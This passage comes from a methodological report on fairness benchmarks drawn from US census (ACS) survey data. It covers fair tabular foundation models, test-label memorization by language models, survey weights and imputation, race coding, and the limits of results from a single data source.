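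The loss of accuracy is more serious at λ = 25. Always guessing the most common answer would give about 64% accuracy, averaged over the five national tasks. TabPFN-2.5 beats that by about 13 points and FairTFM by only 5. Some of FairTFM's apparent fairness may therefore come from giving nearly everyone the same answer, but not all of it can, because its AUC is still 73%, compared with 80% for TabPFN-2.5. The demographic parity gap also varies widely at this setting, averaging 5.9 points with a standard deviation of 14.

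A separate test supports the claim that the training hides the protected attribute. On Alabama's income data, a classifier predicted sex, race or age from the original features with an average AUC of 78%. The average fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the classifier used FairTFM's internal representations at λ = 25 instead.

FairTFM's results against existing fairness methods are mixed. On Alabama's income data, it matched or beat ExpGrad on the two error-rate gaps for sex, but ExpGrad did better on both for age. The comparisons don't include the method that would probably be the strongest rival, which is applying group-specific thresholds to TabPFN-2.5's scores. Thresholds also let a developer set the largest gap allowed, whereas λ only sets how strongly training pushes toward fairness, and changing it means training another model.

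Kenfack and colleagues found the same pattern on 12 tasks from outside the ACS. With λ at 0.7, the average demographic parity gap was 4.9 points, compared with 9.7 for TabPFN-2.5, and accuracy was 4 points lower than TabPFN-2.5's. Three of the 12 tasks use Adult, so the set is not fully independent of census data.

### Adapting to small groups and new states

A tabular foundation model can predict poorly for people whose group is rare among its labeled examples. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, two minority groups each made up 5% of the examples. For a typical person in one of these groups, TabPFN-3 placed only 23% of its weight on examples from the same group.

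The proposed remedy, DR-TFM, retrains only the small part of the model that sets the weights, about 0.016% of its parameters. One version, which needs no information about race or sex, sorts the labeled examples into clusters of similar people and concentrates training on the cluster with the largest errors. In the simulation, this version raised the weight on a minority person's own group from 23% to 56%. The other version draws several subsets from the examples and trains the model to handle unfavorable mixtures of those subsets.

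Kim and colleagues tested both kinds of model on ACSIncome. They divided people by sex and label, and separately by race and label, and recorded the lowest accuracy among the four groups in each division. For example, accuracy is the true positive rate for high-earning women and 100% minus the false positive rate for low-earning women. The table shows the average of the lowest accuracy for sex and the lowest for race.

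| Examples from → tested on | TabPFN-3 | DR-TFM, clusters | DR-TFM, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona → Arizona | 59.9% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| Massachusetts → Massachusetts | 77.0% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| Michigan → Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Arizona → Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Massachusetts → Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |
| Michigan → Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |

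Both versions helped in four of the six cases and hurt whenever the examples came from Massachusetts. High earners are probably more common there, which would leave less to correct. A developer should therefore test the adaptation on labeled records before adopting it, though those records may not exist for a new state.

Results for the worst-served group can improve without narrowing the gap between groups. If the true positive rate rises from 60% to 70% for women and from 70% to 80% for men, the equal opportunity gap stays at 10 points. Part of the improvement could also come from predicting high incomes more often, which a lower threshold would achieve without retraining.

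### Memorized records

The survey's answers may have been in a language model's training data. The PUMS files are public, and folktexts publishes its questions with the correct answers, including those in the test portion. A model that has memorized people's labels will look accurate, and its error rates will look equal across groups, but it won't do as well on new people. General knowledge, such as the fact that most surgeons earn over $50,000, does help with new people.

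One way to detect memorization is to show the model part of a data file and ask it to continue word for word. This works best with columns that can't be inferred from the rest of the row, such as the survey weight "fnlwgt" in Adult, or the person weight and its 80 replicate weights in the ACS files. A model might guess that a married manager works 40 hours a week, but it is very unlikely to guess a long, specific weight unless it was trained on the row. Adult is probably easier to memorize, because it is one small file that people have copied since 1996, while the ACS adds millions of records in hundreds of columns.

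A model may be able to reproduce a row without using that memory in its predictions, especially when it sees a written description instead of the original codes. A researcher can check this by comparing the model's predictions on old records with its predictions on records published after its training data ended. The 2024 PUMS file came out in December 2025, so a model with an earlier cutoff can't have memorized it. Folktexts uses 2018 data by default but accepts other years. The researcher would have to correct for new codes and inflation, and also train an ordinary classifier on each year to see whether the task itself had become harder. If the language model's lead over that classifier shrank on the new records, memorization would be a likely cause.

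The 2024 results make it unlikely that those 17 models were simply recalling ACS labels. Recall would have produced an AUC near 100%, but no model exceeded 58% on ACSMobility, and XGBoost beat them all on ACSIncome. Partial recall remains possible, and the published answers are more likely to be in the training data of later models.

Tabular foundation models trained on artificial tables avoid the problem of test data appearing in training. FairTFM was trained this way, without any census records, and Kim and colleagues describe TabPFN and TabICL as trained on artificial tables too. TabDPT was trained on real tables, so anyone testing it on Adult or the ACS tasks should first check that its training data did not include them.

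## What do the survey records measure badly or leave out?

Researchers using the standard ACS tasks usually count each survey record once and treat every answer as true. But a record can represent anywhere from a few people to hundreds. In 2024, the Census Bureau filled in at least part of the income figure for 31% of people aged 15 or over, and it alters some records to protect privacy. The standard race column also leaves out Hispanic origin. Any of these problems can change a fairness result if it affects one group more than another.

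### Weights

ACSIncome and ACSEmployment use the survey's person weights only to exclude records with a weight below 1. This filter probably removes nobody, because the Census Bureau never gives a record in the full survey a weight that low. But Ding and colleagues say that the data represents the US population only if researchers apply the weights.

In an invented example, a test set contains 200 high earners from each of two groups. In both groups, half live in small towns, which the Bureau samples heavily, and half live in cities.

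| | High earners in each group | Weight of each record | Found in group A | Found in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small towns | 100 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Cities | 100 | 180 | 80 | 60 |
| True positive rate, unweighted | | | 65% | 65% |
| True positive rate, weighted | | | 77% | 61% |

Without weights, the classifier finds 130 of the 200 high earners in each group, and the equal opportunity gap is zero. But each city record represents nine times as many people as a small-town record. The weighted rate for group A is

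(50 × 20 + 80 × 180) ÷ (100 × 20 + 100 × 180) = 77%

The same calculation gives 61% for group B, so the gap is 16 points. The gap arises because the classifier does better in cities for group A and better in small towns for group B. If it did equally well in both places, the weights would make no difference.

People in larger households or in households that respond only during in-person follow-up tend to have larger survey weights, according to the Census Bureau's *Population Controls and Other Methodology for the 2024 ACS 1-Year Estimates*. A model that makes more mistakes about these people will look more accurate in the unweighted sample than it is in the population. If one group includes more of them, the unweighted gap between groups will be wrong too.

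Wadekar and Reiter (2024), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, tested weighted error rates by treating 116,761 respondents to a national drug-use survey as a full population, so they could calculate the true error rates. They drew 500 samples of 10,000 people each, sampling people over 65 at about four times the rate of those under 50. For each sample, they trained classifiers on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest. The unweighted error rates could misrepresent a classifier's performance in the full population, while the weighted rates corrected for the uneven sampling.

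Weights can also affect a fairness method. The theory behind Wang and colleagues' income method assumes independent sampling and estimates each group's share of the population from its share of the records. With ACS data, that estimate is right only if the groups have the same average weight.

Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, reviewed 16 methodological papers and wrote a nine-step guideline for training models on health surveys. Applied to the ACS, its main recommendations would be:

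- Keep people whom the survey sampled together on the same side of the split between training and test data. In the ACS files, that means splitting by household.
- Weight each person's error during training, and use weighted results to choose a model's settings.
- Report weighted performance on the test data.
- Calculate margins of error with a method that reflects how the survey drew its sample.
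- Recalibrate the model before using it on a different population.

Oh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts diabetes from a survey that oversamples older adults. A model trained without weights had an AUC of 78.2% in the sample and 80.9% after weighting the test data. Training with weights raised the weighted AUC to 83.0%, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the benefit of weighted training is uncertain.

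They present the guideline as a check rather than a strict requirement, and say that simpler methods are enough when weighted and unweighted results agree. That is reasonable for the ACS tasks too. A researcher who only wants to compare two algorithms on the same records can do without weights, though a weighted rerun takes little work. But estimating how often a model fails Black workers in the United States requires weights.

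### Replicate weights and sampling error

Even a weighted gap would have come out differently if the Bureau had drawn another sample. The 80 alternative sets of person weights in the files, known as replicate weights, measure this variation. A researcher first calculates the gap with the ordinary weights and calls it X. Repeating the calculation with each replicate set gives 80 more values, X₁ to X₈₀. The standard error is

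SE = √( (4 ÷ 80) × [(X₁ − X)² + (X₂ − X)² + … + (X₈₀ − X)²] )

The standard error is twice the typical (root mean square) difference between a replicate result and X. The formula includes a factor of 4 because the replicate sets change the weights by less than a completely new sample would. If X is a gap of 16 points and the replicate results typically differ from it by 0.6 points, the standard error is 1.2 points and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times 1.2, or about 2.4 points.

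The simpler formula used earlier for margins of error assumes that each person entered the sample independently. In the ACS, whole households enter together, and some addresses have a much higher chance of selection. The Census Bureau publishes "design factors" to correct the formula. In one of its examples, on marital status in Virginia, the factor is 1.4, which would widen a margin of 12 points to about 17. The Bureau will stop publishing design factors after the 2024 files and recommends replicate weights instead.

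Some replicate weights are zero or negative, so these weights are suitable only for calculating standard errors. A researcher keeps the trained model fixed and recalculates its gap with each of the 80 replicate weights. The resulting standard error covers the uncertainty in the test data but not the chance that a different training sample would have produced a different model. It also leaves out errors from imputation and interviewers, so the Bureau describes its standard errors as a lower bound on the total error.

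### Answers the Bureau filled in

When a respondent skips a question, the Census Bureau usually imputes the answer from someone with similar characteristics. The table shows the Bureau's reported 2024 imputation rates for the answers that determine the five tasks' labels. The rates cover everyone who should have answered, a wider population than most of the tasks use.

| Task | Answer behind the label | Imputed in 2024 |
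|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Total income, in whole or in part | 31.1% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commuting time | 22.0% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Medicaid coverage | 18.6% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Medicare coverage | 15.8% |
| ACSEmployment | Employment status | 11.8% |
| ACSMobility | Whether the person moved in the past year | 11.6% |

The protected attributes are far more complete. The Bureau imputed race for 1.5% of people, age for 1.4% and sex for almost nobody. It imputed other ACSIncome features more often, including occupation (20.1%), weekly hours (18.2%) and education (12.3%).

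The income rate has stayed between 31% and 33% since 2020. Part of the problem dates from late 2012. The Census Bureau explains that it stopped following up on incomplete paper forms then, and the number of skipped questions rose. All the standard folktables years, 2014 to 2018, come after that change.

For 2022, total income failed the Census Bureau's quality standard, which requires a response rate of at least 70%. The Bureau published the figures under a waiver, according to its *Item Allocation Rate for Total Income*. Its defense was that total income is the sum of eight components and counts as imputed if any one of them is. A nurse who reported her salary but skipped the question on interest is therefore among the 31% whose total income counts as imputed, although her label would almost certainly be the same either way. Wages, which decide the label for most workers, have a lower imputation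 rate of 20.7%, but many labels may still be based on someone else's pay.

The Bureau's published table gives only national rates, so it doesn't show whether imputation is more common in some groups. Researchers can check this in the original files, which have columns that flag imputed answers, but the standard tasks leave these columns out.

Imputation can make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 50% of US-born workers and 30% of foreign-born workers in some occupation are high earners, and three-quarters of the workers are US-born. Overall, 45% are high earners. Now suppose the Bureau imputes 30% of incomes in both groups by copying from people in the same occupation, without matching on birthplace. The recorded shares are then

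- US-born: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 45% = 48.5%
- Foreign-born: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 45% = 34.5%

The difference falls from 20 points to 14. A model trained on these records will learn a weaker link between birthplace and income than the real one, and tests on similar records will not expose the mistake. Matching on birthplace would avoid this, so the effect depends on which characteristics the Bureau uses to find similar people.

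Imputation can also create a gap between groups. If the Bureau matches people on fewer characteristics than the model uses, imputed labels are harder to predict than reported ones. Suppose that in both groups a model correctly identifies 70% of high earners with reported incomes and 45% of those with imputed incomes. If the Bureau imputed the incomes of 20% of the high earners in group A and 40% in group B, the overall rates are 65% and 60%, a 5-point gap that comes entirely from the difference in missing answers.

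Researchers can check whether imputation explains a gap by calculating it twice, once on all the test records and once on only those with reported labels. Neither result is automatically right, since people who skip income questions may differ from those who answer them. But if the two gaps are similar, imputation is unlikely to be the explanation.

The Bureau also imputes entire records to represent people in dormitories, prisons and other group quarters that the survey did not visit. These roughly double the number of group-quarters records in the 2020–2024 file. The Bureau creates each one from a real interview that is also in the file. A random split could put an interview in the training data and its copy in the test data, which would make a model look better than it is. The effect on national accuracy should be small, because few Americans live in group quarters, but it could be larger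 for young Black men, who are overrepresented in prisons.

### Incomes near the threshold and at the top

Reported incomes have errors too. One person often answers for the whole household and may not know exactly what the others earn. People also round. Someone who earns $51,000 and reports $50,000 gets a negative label in ACSIncome, because a positive label requires an income above $50,000. Rounding probably affects more people at this threshold than it would at $48,500, because $50,000 is a round number. A researcher can test this by moving the threshold slightly and seeing whether the gap changes much.

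The files include a factor that converts dollar amounts to a common year, but the ACSIncome label uses the unconverted income. This hardly matters in a one-year file. In the 2020–2024 file, $50,000 earned in 2020 counts the same as $50,000 earned in 2024, although prices rose by about 21% in between. Anyone who uses the five-year file to get more members of a small group should convert the incomes first.

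The Bureau replaces the highest incomes with their average. This doesn't affect a label for whether someone earns more than $50,000, but it can affect models that predict income in dollars. Suppose the Bureau replaces five incomes of $1 million, $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million and $4.3 million. Each becomes $2 million. The overall average stays the same, but if the person who earned $1 million is the only woman among the five, her recorded income doubles and the gap between her and the men disappears from the data.

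### Changes made to protect privacy

The Bureau's other protections are harder for a researcher to detect. When it swaps records, it pairs households from neighboring areas that match on traits such as the number of adults and children. Totals don't change for any region that includes both areas, so swapping should have little effect on a gap measured across a whole state. It matters more for ACSTravelTime, which uses area codes as features, because swapping can attach a household's commutes to the wrong neighborhood.

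The Bureau's random changes to some people's ages can move them into or out of a task. ACSPublicCoverage, for example, is limited to people under 65. If the Bureau changes a low-income 66-year-old's age to 64, that person enters the task, probably with a positive label that reflects Medicare more than poverty.

The Bureau also looks for people whose characteristics might identify them and replaces some of their answers with values from a statistical model. A member of a small racial group in a mostly white area is easier to identify than a white neighbor, so these changes probably affect small groups more often. The changes could make predictions for these groups look less accurate if the new values don't fit the rest of the record, or more accurate if modeled values are easier to predict than real ones.

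The Census Bureau sometimes withholds answers. In the 2018 file, it withheld ancestry in certain areas and gave the affected records a special code. ACSPublicCoverage, ACSMobility and ACSEmployment all use ancestry as a feature, so a model can learn from the code that a person lives in one of those areas, even in tasks with no location feature.

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 rules out all of these methods except withholding answers. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, says the order is forcing the Bureau to rework its protections. Publishing ages without random changes would serve the order's stated goal of accuracy, but the Bureau would have to protect people by publishing less detail. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families warns of one possible result in the title of *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*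 (2026). Merging racial categories would harm fairness research more than slightly wrong ages do, because researchers can't measure a group at all once its category is merged with others.

### Race and Hispanic origin

The five tasks use a race column with nine codes. Six stand for people who are white, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander, of some other race, or of two or more races. The other three divide American Indians and Alaska Natives by how they described their tribe. Simson and colleagues point out that the US government classifies people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as white. A test that uses this column therefore can't show whether a model treats them differently from other white people.

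The survey records Hispanic origin in a separate column from race, because Hispanic people can be of any race. None of the five tasks includes that column, so researchers who use the standard tasks can't measure how a model treats Hispanic people, who make up almost a fifth of the US population. By contrast, when the Bureau adjusts the person weights, it treats Hispanic people of any race as one group and divides everyone else by race.

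Omitting Hispanic origin also affects comparisons between other groups. Suppose a model gives positive predictions to 45% of white people who are not Hispanic, 25% of white Hispanic people and 30% of Black people. If a fifth of white people are Hispanic, the rate for all white people is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 25% = 41%. The gap between white and Black people is then 11 points, or 15 if the white group excludes Hispanic people. Both figures are correct, so a paper should say which one it reports. To calculate the 15-point gap, a researcher has to add the Hispanic-origin column from the original file.

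A change in coding makes comparisons over time harder still. In 2020 the Bureau redesigned the race question and began recording more of what people write in. Someone who ticks "White" and writes "Mexican", for example, may now count as both white and "some other race", and so as multiracial. In the census, the share of people recorded as multiracial rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, and the coding change explains much of the increase. The ACS also adopted the new approach.

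In the example above, if all the white Hispanic people moved into the multiracial category, the measured gap between white and Black people would grow from 11 to 15 points even if no one's income or prediction changed. A researcher who tests a 2018 model on 2024 data could mistake this for a loss of fairness. Cruz and Hardt compared the four largest racial groups in the 2018 data, which may not be the four largest in newer files. Using the Hispanic-origin column to form the groups reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people who are not Hispanic can also move into the multiracial category.

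In 2019, the survey's relationship column changed from RELP to RELSHIPP. The old codes had one category for spouses and one for unmarried partners, and the new codes divide each into same-sex and opposite-sex couples. Converting the new codes back to the old ones discards this distinction.

The race question may change again. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets federal statistical standards, told agencies to combine race and Hispanic origin in one question and add a category for Middle Eastern or North African people. The Census Bureau had planned to use the new question in the 2027 ACS, but as of December 2025 the Trump administration was reviewing the revision and might reverse it. Records from the 2027 survey would normally appear in late 2028, so fairness researchers will be using answers to the separate questions for some time even if the administration keeps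 the revision.

### Groups that researchers leave out

Researchers discard information about small groups even when a dataset includes it. Simson and colleagues' review of 280 experiments also looked at how researchers handled race in the COMPAS data. COMPAS has six racial categories. Of the 69 papers that used it, 59 explained their handling of race well enough to reconstruct:

| What researchers did with the racial groups | Papers |
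|---|---|
| Removed people in some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all six | 1 |

Of the 59 papers, 53 reduced race to two groups. Only the one paper that kept everyone left Asian and Native American people as separate groups. Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers use two groups because many fairness methods are then easier to apply and compare.

Simson and colleagues also tested whether such choices affect which model looks fairest, using Bank Marketing, a dataset of sales calls by a Portuguese bank. Researchers had prepared it in seven ways across nine papers. They used two versions of the data, treated different attributes as protected (age, job or marital status), and divided people by age at different points. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven preparations and ranked them by F1 score and, separately, by equalized odds gap. On a scale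 where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, average agreement between preparations was 0.75 for F1 but 0.04 for equalized odds gap. One model had the second-smallest gap in one preparation and the second-largest in another.

Some of that instability is expected, since a model that is fair by age need not be fair by marital status. Models with similar gaps can also swap ranks by chance, although the researchers averaged over ten random splits. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt fairness rankings based on one way of forming groups. On the ACS tasks, the fairest model could change depending on whether white people were compared with Black people, all non-white people, or Hispanic people. Incomplete descriptions make this hard to check. For half of the 262 experiments with a prediction task, researchers did not clearly state which features they had used.

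Small groups produce noisy results, and Simson and colleagues recommend reporting that uncertainty instead of removing the people in those groups. This is easier with national ACS data than with COMPAS. ACSIncome has 1,664,500 people for 2018, so a group making up 0.5% of them has about 8,300 records. If a quarter of the group are high earners, the margin of error for a true positive rate near 50% is about 2 points by the simple formula, and about 3 with a design factor of 1.4.

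### What the survey could add

The ACS could fill several of the gaps that Simson and colleagues found in other datasets, but not all of them:

| Characteristic | What the ACS records |
|---|---|
| Disability | Difficulty with seeing, hearing, moving, remembering, dressing or going out |
| Poverty | Income relative to the poverty line, public assistance, food stamps |
| National origin and language | Birthplace, citizenship, ancestry, language at home, ability in English |
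| Family status | Marital status, recent childbirth, relationships within the household |
| Sexual orientation | Nothing directly, but same-sex couples who live together can be identified from 2019 |
| Gender identity | Nothing; the sex question has two answers |
| Religion | Nothing |

The records are unlikely to include religion, because federal law bars the Census Bureau from compelling anyone to disclose their religious beliefs. The data on couples is a weak substitute for data on sexual orientation. It leaves out everyone who is single or lives apart from a partner, so researchers can't use it to measure how a model treats gay people in general.

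Disability is the easiest gap to fill. Every task except ACSIncome already has a yes-or-no disability column among its features, and a researcher can make it the group variable by changing one setting. Separate columns for specific difficulties allow more detail, which helps address Simson and colleagues' concern that a single category lumps together very different conditions. The same model may make different errors for a blind lawyer and a warehouse worker with a back injury. However, the Bureau imputed the answers to each difficulty question for about 12% of people in 2024, and the questions can miss conditions such as diabetes or depression when they don't cause one of the listed difficulties.

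Many people under 65 qualify for Medicare or Medicaid because of a disability, so an accurate model for ACSPublicCoverage should predict public coverage more often for disabled people than for others. To close the demographic parity gap, the model would have to ignore this real difference in eligibility. The equal opportunity gap is a more useful measure because it shows whether the model misses disabled people who have public insurance more often than it misses others who have it.

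## What can results from a single data source show?

Suppose two fairness methods reach the same accuracy on the ACS tasks, but method A leaves a smaller gap between groups than method B. Because the ACS files are so large, this result can be strong evidence that A beat B on these records. It is much weaker evidence that A is better in general, and on its own it is almost no evidence that A would make real decisions fairer.

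### Did method A really win?

Chance can decide a comparison between models even on one dataset. Two models built by the same method can differ because they were trained on different random samples of the records or started from different random numbers, called seeds. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models had very different error rates for the same groups, and that averaging many models removed most of the apparent unfairness. On COMPAS, the groups' false positive rates differed by only about 2 to 3 percentage points after averaging, much less than many papers report. Most researchers compare a few single models, each chosen with a handful of seeds.

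Suppose a method leaves an average gap of 6 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points across random seeds. A researcher who tries ten seeds and reports the smallest gap will typically report about 3 points. A second method with the same average, run once, will typically show a gap of 6 points, so the first method will appear to halve the gap even though the two are equally good.

Repeated use of the same records causes a similar problem. Researchers try several versions of a method and publish the one with the best test results, and the next team does the same. The test records have then helped to choose the method, so they make it look better than it is. If 20 versions are equally good and their test errors are independent, the best one will look too accurate by about

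1.87 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ people in the test set)

With a true accuracy of 80% and a fifth of the data in the test set, this gives:

| | People in the test set | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 200 | 5.3 points |
| ACSIncome, Utah 2018 | 3,267 | 1.3 points |
| Adult | 9,768 | 0.8 points |
| ACSIncome, national 2018 | 332,900 | 0.1 points |

The real figures should be smaller, because versions tested on the same people make many of the same mistakes. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a one-point gain on the national data, though it could easily explain one on German Credit. Fairness gaps need more caution because they depend on the smaller group. If that group has 1,000 high earners in the test set and the model finds about half of them, picking the best of 20 versions can inflate the measured true positive rate by about 3 points.

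Folktables has no official test set, so each paper can draw a new one, which slightly reduces the risk of tuning methods to a particular test set. But every random split of California's 2018 records comes from the same state and year, so a method whose design happens to suit those incomes will do well on all of them. A better check would be to run published methods, with their settings unchanged, on the 2024 records.

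### Five tasks, one set of people

The five national tasks for 2018 together have 8.1 million rows, but the survey file they come from covers only about 3.2 million people, so each person appears in two or three tasks on average. Nearly everyone in ACSTravelTime is also in ACSIncome, because people with jobs usually have incomes.

A method that wins on all five tasks has not passed five independent tests. If the results of n tests have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent tests:

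n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the answer is 1.7.

Using different people for each task would remove the overlap but leave a more serious dependence. All five tasks come from the same questionnaire in the same country, with the same racial categories and the same method of filling in missing answers. A weakness in any of these can affect every task. Adding records from a million more Americans would show more precisely how a method performs on the ACS, but not how it performs on Dutch census records or mortgage applications.

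Errors in a shared source also spread to the papers that use it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cutoff to defendants who did not reoffend but not to those who did. The files therefore contained too many reoffenders, and researchers had reused them without noticing. Similarly, every paper that uses the standard ACSEmployment labels counts soldiers as not employed.

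The evidence for group-specific thresholds has this limit too. Ten of the 11 runs in the comparison of 11,000 models used ACS records, so the comparison covers only two surveys.

### What happened on 44 datasets

*Bias Begins with Data* introduces FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets that allows a broader test. The paper defines a "scenario" as a dataset together with a protected attribute, or a combination of attributes such as race and sex, which gives 136 scenarios. The study tested seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on five random splits of the data in each scenario, producing 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models.

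In many cases, a method changed the results by no more than one percentage point. LFR, grid search and adversarial debiasing often ranked well, but their rankings varied widely and no method was consistently best. LFR sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

The choice of datasets could change the conclusion. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven methods never came first on either fairness measure. In the full collection, all seven came first at least once on the measure the paper calls equalized odds. (Its formula compares only true positive rates, so it is the equal opportunity gap.) Some of those wins are probably luck, since even a mediocre method has many chances to come first in 136 scenarios. But a researcher who tested only the three popular datasets would have had no reason to use those three methods.

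LFR's good rankings are surprising given its poor results on the ACS tasks. One reason may be that FairGround ranked fairness and performance separately, so a method could rank first on fairness while losing a lot of accuracy. Cruz and Hardt compared accuracy at equal levels of fairness and used stronger models. It is also unclear which postprocessing method the FairGround experiment included, because the text names group-specific thresholds but a results table names calibrated equalized odds, a different method. The unstable rankings are therefore good evidence against declaring a general winner from one dataset, but they don't test whether thresholds on a strong model are hard to beat.

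To learn why a method works on one dataset and fails on another, the researchers also trained models to predict each method's effect from 27 properties of the data. The most influential property overall was how well the other features predict the protected attribute. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. A developer could measure these properties in their own data and give more weight to results from similar datasets.

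Even the 44 datasets in FairGround are less varied than their number suggests. Nearly 60% come from the United States. All four German datasets are versions of German Credit, and the six Portuguese ones are four versions of Bank Marketing and two sets of student records. Counting each family of related datasets once leaves 22 sources, three of them artificial.

### Choosing datasets on which methods disagree

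Few researchers can test on all 136 scenarios. If every method behaves the same way on two datasets, the second adds little, so FairGround's creators looked for datasets on which the methods behave differently:

1. For each scenario, record how much each method changed accuracy and fairness compared with the ordinary model.
2. Calculate the rank correlation between every pair of scenarios. A value near 1 means that the methods had similar effects in both.
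3. Start with the scenario that has the lowest average correlation with all the others.
4. Add the scenario with the lowest average correlation with those already chosen, and drop other scenarios from the same dataset.
5. Stop at five scenarios, or continue until no remaining scenario has an average correlation below zero.

The short version covers ACSPublicCoverage by race, a heart disease dataset by sex, US mortgage applications by sex and race, New York police stops by sex, race and age, and a small version of ACSEmployment by race. The long version has 22 scenarios, six of them from the ACS.

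Two of the five ACS tasks are therefore different enough to belong in the same small collection, even though they share respondents. ACSIncome, the task most researchers choose, is only in the longer list, and Adult is in neither. This is a good reason to add ACSPublicCoverage before running another income task.

The selection method can count noise as variety, because random rankings have correlations near zero. The heart disease dataset describes only 303 people, and with a test set of about 100, chance can easily put methods in the wrong order. The long list also includes both the full and the small versions of ACSPublicCoverage, which hardly count as two sources. Researchers who use these collections should still check how many people each result depends on.

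### Would a real decision be fairer?

No one makes decisions by predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, since a bank or agency that needs to know someone's income asks for a pay slip or a tax return. As with Adult, it is therefore unclear whom a wrong prediction on ACSIncome would harm.

ACSPublicCoverage seems closer to a real use, since a state might want to find people who qualify for public insurance but haven't enrolled. But the label records who is enrolled, so the people the state wants to reach have negative labels, and predicting coverage for them counts as an error. A fairness method that reduces false positives could make the model worse at finding them.

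In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao, Zhou and colleagues argued generally against using benchmarks detached from their setting. They wrote about tools that estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date. Courts may lawfully detain people to stop them from fleeing, but the data usually don't separate flight from appearances missed because of work, childcare or transport problems. A tool with equal error rates across groups for missed appearances may therefore still have unequal error rates for flight.

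People also decide what to do with a prediction. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" defendants ranged from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool. Judges can ignore a tool's recommendation, and some studies suggest that they do so more often for Black defendants. Suppose a tool recommends release for 70% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges reject 10% of those recommendations in one group and 25% in the other, and release no one else, they release 63% of the first group and 52.5% of the second. Their decisions have a demographic parity gap of 10.5 percentage points, even though the tool's recommendations have none.

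Researchers who don't know the setting can even misjudge which prediction favors the person being assessed. One of the paper's authors had reviewed several manuscripts that treated a "high-risk" prediction as the outcome a defendant would want, because it is the positive label in the dataset.

Bao and colleagues prefer a well-designed simulation to COMPAS when the data's real-world origin is irrelevant to a test. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts their concerns but still uses COMPAS, to allow comparison with an earlier method tested on the same data. It presents the result as a technical comparison only, which is a reasonable compromise if readers notice the warning.

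Ding and colleagues cited an early version of this critique in 2021 and drew a similar distinction for their own tasks. Social scientists use census data to study inequality in jobs, income and housing. The ACS tasks are meant instead to compare methods, to see how fairness measures relate to each other, and to test whether results carry over from one place to another. Ding and colleagues do not claim that a better score on ACSIncome makes anything in society fairer.

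This is a good answer to the charge of misrepresenting an institution, because the tasks don't represent one. It doesn't explain why a ranking on an invented task should guide someone with a real one. The distinction is also hard to maintain, because the same paper suggests that research on how these models behave in new places is highly relevant to policy on risk assessment tools.

Results from a single data source can refute the idea that a fair model stays fair wherever someone uses it, because one clear failure is enough, and the ACS tasks produced many. A success on the same data doesn't prove that the idea is true. A developer can therefore use the ACS to find weaknesses in a method, but needs data from the actual decision to show that the method helps.

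### When does unequal performance show unfairness?

Even with suitable data, a gap between groups can be hard to interpret. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible predictor usually performs unequally when groups differ. The X-shifts and Y|X-shifts found between states can also occur between groups, and the two types of shift have different implications.

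In this invented example, a model is equally accurate for both groups within each type of work:

| | Accuracy | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried workers | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Self-employed workers | 70% | 20% | 60% |

Overall accuracy is 86% for group A and 78% for group B, but the model is no less accurate for a self-employed person in group B than for one in group A. Overall accuracy is lower for group B because it has more self-employed people, whose incomes are harder to predict.

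Pfohl and colleagues propose a test for this. A researcher reweights the whole population so that it has the same mix of characteristics as the group, and then calculates

unexplained difference = performance for the group − performance for the reweighted population

For group B, the reweighted accuracy is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%, so the unexplained difference is zero. If the model were right about only 80% of salaried workers in group B, the group's accuracy would fall to 74%. With two groups of the same size, the reweighted accuracy would then be 76.7%, leaving 2.7 points that the type of work doesn't explain.

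The test gave different results on two ACS tasks when people were divided by race and ethnicity. On ACSIncome, the features explained more of the differences in performance, and adding each person's group as an input improved predictions only slightly. On ACSPublicCoverage, the features generally did not explain the differences, and adding the group improved predictions for nearly every group. People of different races with the same recorded features apparently have different chances of public coverage, which is a Y|X-shift between groups.

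People sometimes remove race from a model to make it fairer. On ACSPublicCoverage, models without race were slightly miscalibrated for nearly all groups. On ACSIncome, the clearest problem was in the "Other" group. Adding race as a feature did not fix it, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the shared model fitted this group poorly because it had few members in the data.

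An unexplained difference of zero doesn't prove that a model is fair. If a developer collected too little information about self-employed people, the model would be bad for all of them, and the test would count group B's losses as explained by the type of work. More of group B might also be self-employed because of discrimination in hiring. If the labels are wrong or the sample leaves people out, the test can mislead in either direction. The test also assumes that the fairest model is the one that predicts most accurately for each group, which suits deciding which patients need a checkup better than deciding whom to jail.

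### What other data could add

No single dataset has both the ACS's quality and a real decision behind it:

| Source | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
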